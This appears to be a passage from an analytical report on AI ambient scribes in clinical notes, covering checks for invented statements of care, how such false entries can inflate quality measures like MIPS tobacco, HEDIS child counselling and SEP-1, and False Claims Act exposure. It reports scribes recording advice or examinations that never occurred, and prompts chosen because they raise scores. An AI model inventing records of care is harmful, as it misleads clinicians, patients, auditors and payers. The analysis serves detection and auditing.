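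Fox and colleagues improved omission detection by splitting the task into small checks. A model listed the facts in the transcript, then checked whether the note contained each one. Their best methods still found only 25% to 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 3% to 6% of clean notes. A developer would reverse the procedure to look for false statements of care, checking each claim in the note against the source.

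Chung and colleagues (2026) tested a checker of this type on summaries of hospital stays. Fox and colleagues report in their census that its best version agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements (95% confidence interval 92.3% to 94.0%). This is impressive, but the figure alone does not show how many false statements the checker found. If 95% of the statements were accurate, a checker that approved everything would agree with a perfect reviewer 95% of the time.

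The checker also had the patient's record, which is a natural source for a summary of a hospital stay, but an ambient scribe's note describes a visit that may have no other record. The earlier chart would help a judge confirm an old diagnosis or test result, but it could not show what the clinician examined today. If someone signed a note with a false examination last month, the chart could even lead the judge to accept a later summary that repeated it.

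### Silent examinations and transcript links

A language-model judge has no better evidence about silent examinations than a person reading the same transcript. In the earlier example of 100 patients, the clinician listened to 80 chests in silence and skipped the other 20. If the scribe writes "chest clear" in every note, a judge that requires spoken support will flag all 100 lines, 80 of them wrongly. If the judge instead accepts reasonable clinical inference, it will pass all 100, including the 20 false ones. A better language model would not be able to tell the two groups apart if their recordings sound the same.

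If the clinician says "Let me have a listen to your chest", a judge could accept that an examination happened and still mark "clear" as a finding for the clinician to confirm. Without such clues, it would be more accurate for the software to report that the recording contains no chest examination, rather than label the line an error, and to ask whether the clinician performed one. The question is most useful straight after the visit.

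Transcript checks work much better for advice and symptom questions, which require speech, than for silent examinations. They can also compare "ECG performed" in a note with a conversation in which the clinician tells the patient to book one. For telephone visits, they could flag every finding that requires touch or a stethoscope, with little risk of a false alarm. A clinic could start with these checks and ask clinicians to confirm silent examinations themselves.

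Links from the note to the transcript would let clinicians do some of this checking themselves. When a clinician selected a sentence, the software would show the passage it was based on. In the census case about aspirin, the link from the recorded advice should lead to the clinician's question about what a previous doctor had said, and anyone who read that question would see the mistake. In the telephone case, the link from the recorded examination of the rash would lead to the patient's own description.

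A link could also give false reassurance. It shows that the software found a related passage, and a hurried clinician might take that as proof of the sentence without opening the link. A real examination done in silence would have no link, just like an invented one, so clinicians should question an unlinked sentence rather than automatically delete it.

NHS England suggests that buyers ask suppliers whether users can review and correct the transcript, and how long the product keeps each type of data. If the software deletes the transcript at sign-off, the clinician can follow links from the note to the transcript during the review, but an auditor who later doubts the note cannot.

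### Patients as readers

Patients may also be able to spot errors in the note, since they attended the visit and have fewer appointments to confuse it with. A patient may well know, for example, that nobody examined their abdomen. KFF Health News describes how Jeannine Urban's doctor in Pennsylvania showed her the AI summary at the end of a 30-minute check-up. At the end of a visit, the patient and clinician both still remember it, and the clinician can correct the draft before signing. The case shows that such a review can fit into an ordinary appointment, but one patient's experience can't show how many errors patients would find.

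Patients can probably check some lines of a note better than others. Most could say whether a doctor had asked about chest pain or advised them to stop drinking, but fewer would recognise "PERRLA" as a record of a pupil examination. Patients can also forget questions, or not realise that a doctor was observing their breathing or gait while they talked. A short, plain-language list of what the clinician examined, asked and advised would be easier for them to check than the full note, though the clinician would still have to resolve any disagreement.

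Some patients find an error only later, as Jose Saucedo says he did at Sharp HealthCare. NHS England's guidance states that data protection law gives patients the right to request corrections to inaccurate records, and to obtain copies of the recording and transcript if the organisation still holds them. This is more than the Washington court allowed. Once a patient asks for copies, the organisation should pause deletion of that patient's data. But a patient has no reason to ask before reading the note, and by then the organisation may have deleted the recording because the clinician signed the note as accurate.

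## Which false statements can raise a quality score, and by how much

A false statement left in a signed note can raise a quality score directly only if the note's text counts as proof for that measure. If the measure uses a billing code, a field in the record or a scored questionnaire, the statement has no effect until a person or a program converts it into that form.

### Advice to stop smoking

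The Merit-based Incentive Payment System (MIPS) adjusts what Medicare pays clinicians according to their performance. CMS's *Preventive Care and Screening* sets out the 2026 tobacco measure for clinicians who report it on their Medicare claims. The measure produces several rates, but MIPS scores clinicians on the share of known tobacco users who received help quitting. Medication and counselling of three minutes or less both count as help, but a leaflet does not.

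The clinician reports help with quitting smoking by putting the code G9906 on the claim. The claim does not include the note, so a false "advised to stop smoking" in the note raises the score only if it leads a coder, a program or the clinician to pick that code. If a clinician reports the measure more than once for a patient, CMS uses the most advantageous code, so one false record of advice can override accurate reports that the clinician gave no advice at other visits.

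A note can also raise the score by recording a smoker as a non-smoker when nobody asked about tobacco. The scored rate covers only patients whom the clinician has identified as tobacco users. Suppose a practice has 100 smokers and advises 50 of them, for a score of 50%. If the notes wrongly describe ten of the other 50 as non-smokers, and the practice codes them that way, the denominator falls to 90 and the score rises to 55.6%, even though no extra advice was recorded. CMS uses the most recent documented status, so a wrong entry late in the year can replace a correct one. The Australian clinicians surveyed by Memon and colleagues listed smoking status among the details their scribe had invented.

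Software computes a separate electronic version of the measure from structured data. The eCQI Resource Center lists this version for 2026 and 2027 in *Preventive Care and Screening*. It says smoking status must come from an assessment with a code from LOINC, a standard vocabulary for tests and observations. A sentence in the note therefore does not affect this version of the measure by itself. If a scribe also filled in the coded field, a false statement could affect it.

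### Diet and exercise advice for children

US health insurers report their performance through the Healthcare Effectiveness Data and Information Set (HEDIS). One of its measures covers children aged 3 to 17 who had an outpatient visit and counts those whose records show a body mass index percentile, counselling on nutrition and counselling on physical activity. Health Plan of Nevada (2025) lists no changes to the measure for 2026.

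New Hampshire Medicaid Quality's *Weight Assessment and Counseling for Nutrition and Physical Activity for Children/Adolescents* describes how an insurer draws a sample of children, looks for the service in its claims data, and then has reviewers search the notes in the medical records of the children it has not yet counted. A false sentence in a note can raise the score only if the child is in that last group. If claims already account for 200 children in a sample of 400, false counselling lines in the records of 20 others would raise the score by five percentage points.

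Reviewers accept brief wording. BCBSOK's *Assess Childhood and Adolescent Weight and Nutrition and Activity Counseling* includes a checklist showing that the clinician addressed nutrition and activity, and "anticipatory guidance", the usual term for routine advice to parents. WellSense's *WCC HEDIS Tip Sheet* offers a sample sentence about encouraging the child to eat more fruit and vegetables. A scribe could easily produce such a sentence for almost any child, and it would contain no specific detail that the clinician could recognise as wrong.

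Johns Hopkins Medicine advises that services count whatever the purpose of the visit, as long as the required documentation is present, and that counselling by telephone qualifies. A line about diet in a note on an ear infection could therefore satisfy the nutrition part. However, WellSense excludes dietary advice for an acute illness, and Rady Children's *Weight Assessment and Counseling* (2026) says that "cleared for sports" does not count by itself.

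The same guidance gives "child rides tricycle in the yard" as an example of documented activity counselling. A parent might mention the tricycle without receiving any advice. The note would be true, but the score would count counselling that did not happen, so even an accurate scribe can raise this score without any change in care. Better detection of false statements would not fix this, because reviewers accept a true statement about the child's activity as evidence of counselling.

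The percentile requirement is harder to meet by accident because it calls for a number or a plotted chart. It is also the only part of the measure that counts towards the health plan ratings of the National Committee for Quality Assurance, which runs HEDIS. According to Health Plan of Nevada, the measure is also used in a CMS rating system, so the counselling parts may still affect an insurer.

### The repeat assessment in sepsis

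SEP-1 is a US hospital measure that covers treatments and checks, with time limits, for severe sepsis and septic shock. After giving fluids to a patient in septic shock, the clinician must reassess fluid status and whether enough blood is reaching the tissues. A hospital training sheet, *SEP-1 Repeat Volume Status and Tissue Perfusion Assessment*, lists the checks that may make up this assessment, including peripheral pulses, skin colour and urine output, and gives a limit of six hours from the onset of shock.

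A few words in a note can count as documentation of a whole assessment. In Quality Reporting Center's *SEP-1 Early Management Bundle, Severe Sepsis/Septic Shock* (2018), a hospital employee asks whether "sepsis exam done" is enough. CMS's support contractor says it is, if a physician wrote it within the time limit, and that the physician does not also have to document the individual checks. Another employee asks about a note saying that the physician completed a review of systems. The contractor accepts that too, although a symptom review does not cover the patient's pulses or skin.

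That second answer matters for scribes because a symptom review is a standard part of a drafted note. A scribe, or its template, could add the qualifying words to an emergency department note even if no one had the sepsis measure in mind. In the visits Berdahl's team observed, more than half of the physicians' notes already contained a stock sentence recording the remaining body systems as negative.

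The answers date from December 2018 and applied to patients discharged in the first half of 2019, so hospitals should check them against the current manual. The 2023 training sheet still defines the requirement as documentation that the assessment took place. Quality Reporting Center's *Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock* (2025), a contractor's review of changes to the measure, covers changes to fluids, lactate tests and several other items but none to the repeat assessment. It is therefore plausible, but not proven, that short statements still count.

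It was reasonable to accept short attestations, because they save busy clinicians from copying out findings. In a 2016 mailing-list exchange, *SEP-1 Specification Manual for January 2017 Discharges*, a correspondent who evidently helped shape the rule welcomes the end of the requirement for greater detail: "Our goal wasn't to make people document but rather to conduct an exam". Short attestations work well when the person attesting has to think about what they did, but much less well when software drafts them.

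Quality Reporting Center's *CMS Hospital Inpatient Quality Reporting Program Measures for the FY 2028 Payment* (2026) still lists SEP-1 as a required measure and gives the medical record as its source, while most of the other measures use claims or electronic data. The center's *Updated Specifications Manual* (2026) extends SEP-1 to 2027 discharges and revises the instructions for extracting the data. Hospitals at first earned credit just for reporting the measure. Healio's *Changes to SEP-1 sepsis management bundle spark concern among experts* (2023) describes a plan to tie payment to the results, starting in fiscal year 2026.

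Software can help with the extraction. Epic's *SEP1_AUTOPOP_RE_ASMT* describes a database table that stores an automatically filled yes or no for the repeat assessment, along with the identifier of the note, order or chart entry that first documents it. The description does not explain how the software recognises an assessment, so it is unclear whether a sentence written by a scribe would be enough. An auditor could use the stored identifier to find the entry behind each "yes".

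CMS also checks the data that hospitals submit, as Quality Reporting Center's *Hospital IQR FY 2026 Program Guide* (2024) explains. But this check offers little protection against a false statement of care if the checker works from the same record, because a second reader who finds "sepsis exam done" in the note will agree with the first.

### Questionnaires, attestations and examinations

Depression screening is less exposed. Clinigence's *2026 Traditional MIPS* lists a measure for screening with a follow-up plan. The measure requires a standardised questionnaire, so a careful reviewer should not accept the invented line from the first section, "Depression screening completed, negative", if the chart contains no questionnaire. A draft that also supplied the questionnaire's name and a score would be more dangerous, but the clinic could still look for the completed form, a check that does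 not depend on the note.

CMS's *2026 Cross Cutting Quality Measures* includes a measure of medication lists, defined as the percentage of visits at which the clinician attests to documenting the patient's current medicines using all immediately available resources. A template that adds "medications reviewed and updated" to every note could lead a clinician or coder to report that attestation for visits where nobody went through the list.

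The same distinction applies to fall risk assessments and diabetic foot examinations. If a reviewer may accept "fall risk assessed" or "feet examined, sensation intact", the drafted sentence is enough. If the measure requires a scored test, the name of the instrument used on the foot, or a coded result, the sentence must include more invented detail or someone must enter the result separately.

The table compares the measures for which the form of the evidence is clear.

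| Measure | What satisfies it | Effect of a false sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco, claims version | A code reporting help to stop | Indirect, through whoever chooses the code |
| Tobacco, electronic version | Structured data | None unless someone fills in the field |
| Child nutrition and activity | A claim, or wording in the record | Direct when a reviewer searches the record |
| SEP-1 repeat assessment | Documentation within the time limit | Direct, if short statements still count |
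| Depression screening | A standardised questionnaire, with a plan if positive | Limited unless the draft invents a result |
| Medication list | The clinician's attestation | Indirect, by prompting the attestation |

Clinics can often report on the same topic using different versions of a measure, so the effect of a false statement on the score depends on the version as well as the topic. For example, the eCQI Resource Center's *Weight Assessment and Counseling for Nutrition and Physical Activity for Children/Adolescents* lists an electronic version of the child counselling measure for 2026.

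### How much a score can rise

A simple formula gives the size of the effect when reviewers accept the note as proof:

Measured rate = t(1 − o) + (1 − t)f(1 − d)

Here t is the share of patients who received the care, and o is the share of that care missing from the notes. Among patients who did not receive it, f is the share whose draft note records it, and d is the share of those false entries that clinicians delete before signing. The first half of the formula counts real care that the notes record, and the second half counts false entries that remain in the signed notes.

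Suppose 60% of patients receive a particular kind of advice. Before the clinic adopts a scribe, its notes omit a quarter of this advice and contain no false records of it, so the measured rate is 0.60 × 0.75, or 45%. With the scribe, the notes omit only 10% of the advice, so the share of patients whose advice is correctly recorded rises to 54%. The scribe also adds false records of advice to 10% of the drafts for patients who received none, and clinicians delete 30% of these. The rest add 0.40 × 0.10 × 0.70, or 2.8 percentage points, which brings the measured rate to 56.8%.

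The score has risen by 11.8 percentage points, although the clinicians are giving as much advice as before. Nine of those points come from better recording, and the other 2.8 come from notes that record advice no one gave. About one in twenty of the patients now counted as advised received no advice.

These inputs are illustrative. The 30% deletion rate is close to the rate at which physicians removed planted errors from draft messages, but nobody has established the rate for notes. The assumption that clinicians made no false entries before the scribe is certainly too favorable to them, since Luck and colleagues found that records showed about 19% of undone care as done. The next table repeats the calculation with different rates of false entries in the clinicians' own notes and the same figures for the scribe.

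| Undelivered care recorded as done before the scribe | Score before | Score after | Rise | Part due to false entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45.0% | 56.8% | 11.8 points | +2.8 points |
| 5% | 47.0% | 56.8% | 9.8 points | +0.8 points |
| 7% | 47.8% | 56.8% | 9.0 points | 0 |
| 19% | 52.6% | 56.8% | 4.2 points | −4.8 points |

In the last row, the scribe makes the score more accurate. Better recording still adds nine points, but the notes contain fewer false claims than clinicians used to write themselves, which lowers the score by 4.8 points. A clinic that assumes its notes had no false claims before the scribe could therefore blame the scribe for false entries, even though the scribe reduced them.

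The scribe's rate of false claims, f, varies widely with the cause. The Fox audit found roughly nine separate errors of invented advice or denied symptoms in 565 notes, or 1.6%, and no single quality measure would cover all of them. Even if one did, that rate would add only 0.4 points in the example above. The audit's strict panel probably missed some errors, but the true rate would have to be several times higher to change a score much.

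If a template adds the advice to every draft, f is 100% and no real advice goes unrecorded. With the same deletion rate, the score rises to 88%, of which 28 points are false. The score is also much less useful for comparing clinics. A clinic that advises 40% of its patients would score 82%, so a 20-point difference in care between the two clinics would appear as a six-point difference in their scores.

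False claims raise the score more when clinicians advise fewer patients. At the original rates, they add 0.7 points if clinicians advise 90% of patients and 5.6 points if clinicians advise only 20%.

Many measures also require only one record of care in a year, so each visit is another chance for a false statement to raise the score. In the example, 7% of visits without advice end with a false claim in the signed note. If each patient who never received advice has four visits, and the errors are independent, about 25% of them will have at least one false claim that year (1 − 0.93^4). False claims then add 10 points to the score instead of 2.8. The real figure would probably fall between the two, because the same template or kind of conversation may cause repeated errors, which makes them unlikely to be fully independent.

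For SEP-1 the effect is smaller, because a hospital gets credit for a patient only if the staff meet every requirement that applies. Suppose 100 patients need the repeat assessment, and 60 of them receive everything else on time. If 45 of those 60 are reassessed, the hospital scores 45%. False statements in 7% of the notes for the other 15 would add about one patient, raising the score to about 46%. If a phrase recording the reassessment appeared in all 100 notes within the time limit, the score would rise to 60%. The remaining 40 patients still wouldn't count, because their care missed another requirement.

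### Reading a rise after a clinic adopts a scribe

A rise in a health system's screening or counselling rate after it introduces a scribe has several possible explanations. In the example, any of three changes could raise the score from 45% to 56.8%. The notes might now omit only 5.3% of the advice given, with no false entries. Clinicians freed from typing might instead be advising 76% of patients rather than 60%, while their notes remain as incomplete as before. Or neither the advice nor its documentation might have improved, and the signed notes might record advice for 29.5% of the patients who received none.

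Checking whether documented care took place requires evidence from outside the notes. For advice and questions, recordings of the visits would usually be enough. Auditors would need to check some patients whom the measure counted, to find false entries, and some whom it did not count, to find missing ones. If they checked 100 counted patients and found five with no advice on the recording, the true share could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. That range is narrow enough to rule out a very high rate of false entries, but too wide to compare two similar products.

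The period before adoption is harder to audit because most clinics have no recordings from it. Auditors could measure the scribe's false entries but would not know how many the clinicians used to write. The Gold Coast evaluation suggests a solution, because its scribe ran silently in five clinics before the trial began. With patients' consent, a clinic could let the software record visits for a few weeks while clinicians write their notes as usual, then keep the recordings for comparison. It would also have to stop the vendor from deleting them on the normal schedule.

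Researchers also need a comparison group, because screening rates can rise when an insurer starts a campaign, staff begin handing out questionnaires or CMS changes the measure. If some clinics adopted the scribe several months after others, researchers could check whether each group's scores rose when it adopted the scribe. If they did, that would show that the scribe affected the scores, and the recordings would show how much of the increase came from care that took place.

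In their feedback study, Schwartz and colleagues could tell real increases in care from false entries in the notes because actors had recorded the visits. Quality scores alone would not have separated the two.

### Inflation that nobody intends

All of the increases above can happen without anyone cheating. A vendor who wants complete notes, a clinician who wants less typing and an administrator who wants the clinic to get credit for its work can each reasonably prefer a scribe that mentions diet and exercise in every child's note. Mercy Care's *Weight Assessment and Counseling for Nutritional and Physical Activity for Children/Adolescents* gives clinics the ordinary advice to use checklists, pre-populated forms or electronic records to document every component of the measure. A pre-populated form becomes a source of false entries when it arrives already completed and the clinician does not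 change it.

A clinic or vendor that selects for the score itself can favor a scribe that records care which did not occur. Suppose a clinic tries two scribes on similar patients, 60% of whom receive the advice. Scribe 1 misses 10% of the advice and never records advice that wasn't given, so the clinic scores 54%. Scribe 2 misses 12%, but also records advice in 15% of drafts for patients who received none. If clinicians delete 30% of those false entries, the clinic scores 57%. An administrator who looks only at the score will choose Scribe 2, even though it misses more real advice and records advice that wasn't given.

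Repeated selection could make the problem worse. A vendor that tested many prompts and kept the highest-scoring ones would tend to select prompts that produce sentences that count toward the score, even if nobody asked for false statements or understood why those prompts did well. The remedy is to check each version for false entries too, for example by running it on recordings of visits where the advice was not given and rejecting it if it records the advice anyway.

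Deliberate inflation would look much the same in the record. A manager could put the sentence in a template to raise the score, knowing that clinicians often skip the advice, or to save time, believing that they always give it. An investigator would need emails, test results or complaints showing what the manager knew to tell the two apart.

### Submitting data or bills for care not given

CMS's tobacco specification is for clinicians who perform the actions it describes. If a patient who uses tobacco received help quitting, the clinician is supposed to report G9906, and if not, G9908. The correct code depends on what happened to the patient, so a signed note that records help the patient never received does not make G9906 correct. MIPS also requires clinicians to certify that the data they submit are true, accurate and complete to the best of their knowledge.

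A false record of smoking advice can support a bill as well as a score. Medicare pays separately for longer counselling under billing codes 99406 and 99407, and CMS accepts those services as help under the tobacco measure. The bill depends on how long the counselling lasted, so a short remark would not justify it. But if a draft invents both the advice and its duration, the clinic could charge for a service the patient never received.

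The False Claims Act, the main US law on false bills to the government, applies to people who knowingly submit a false claim for payment or knowingly make a false record that matters to such a claim. "Knowingly" covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and the government does not have to prove specific intent to defraud. The penalties include three times the government's loss and a further sum for each claim.

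An honest clinician who overlooks one invented sentence is therefore unlikely to be liable under the Act, though the clinic may still have to correct the bill. The risk is much greater for a clinic that learns its template adds counselling to every note but keeps using it. Signing drafts in bulk without opening them might also count as reckless disregard. The clinic remains responsible for the claims it submits even when a vendor is involved, although a vendor that knowingly caused false claims could be liable too.

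The law is harder to apply to quality scores because a quality code is not itself a request for payment. A false score can still increase what Medicare pays through a later adjustment, and knowingly reporting a false score that did so could fall under the Act. Lawyers might dispute whether a few false entries changed the payment. In the earlier example, 2.8 points might move a clinic across a payment threshold or leave its payment unchanged.

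Medicare providers who identify an overpayment must generally report and return it within 60 days. So if an audit of scribe notes finds that a template caused the clinic to bill for counselling that did not take place, the clinic has to work out which past claims relied on the template's wording, because correcting the template only affects future visits.
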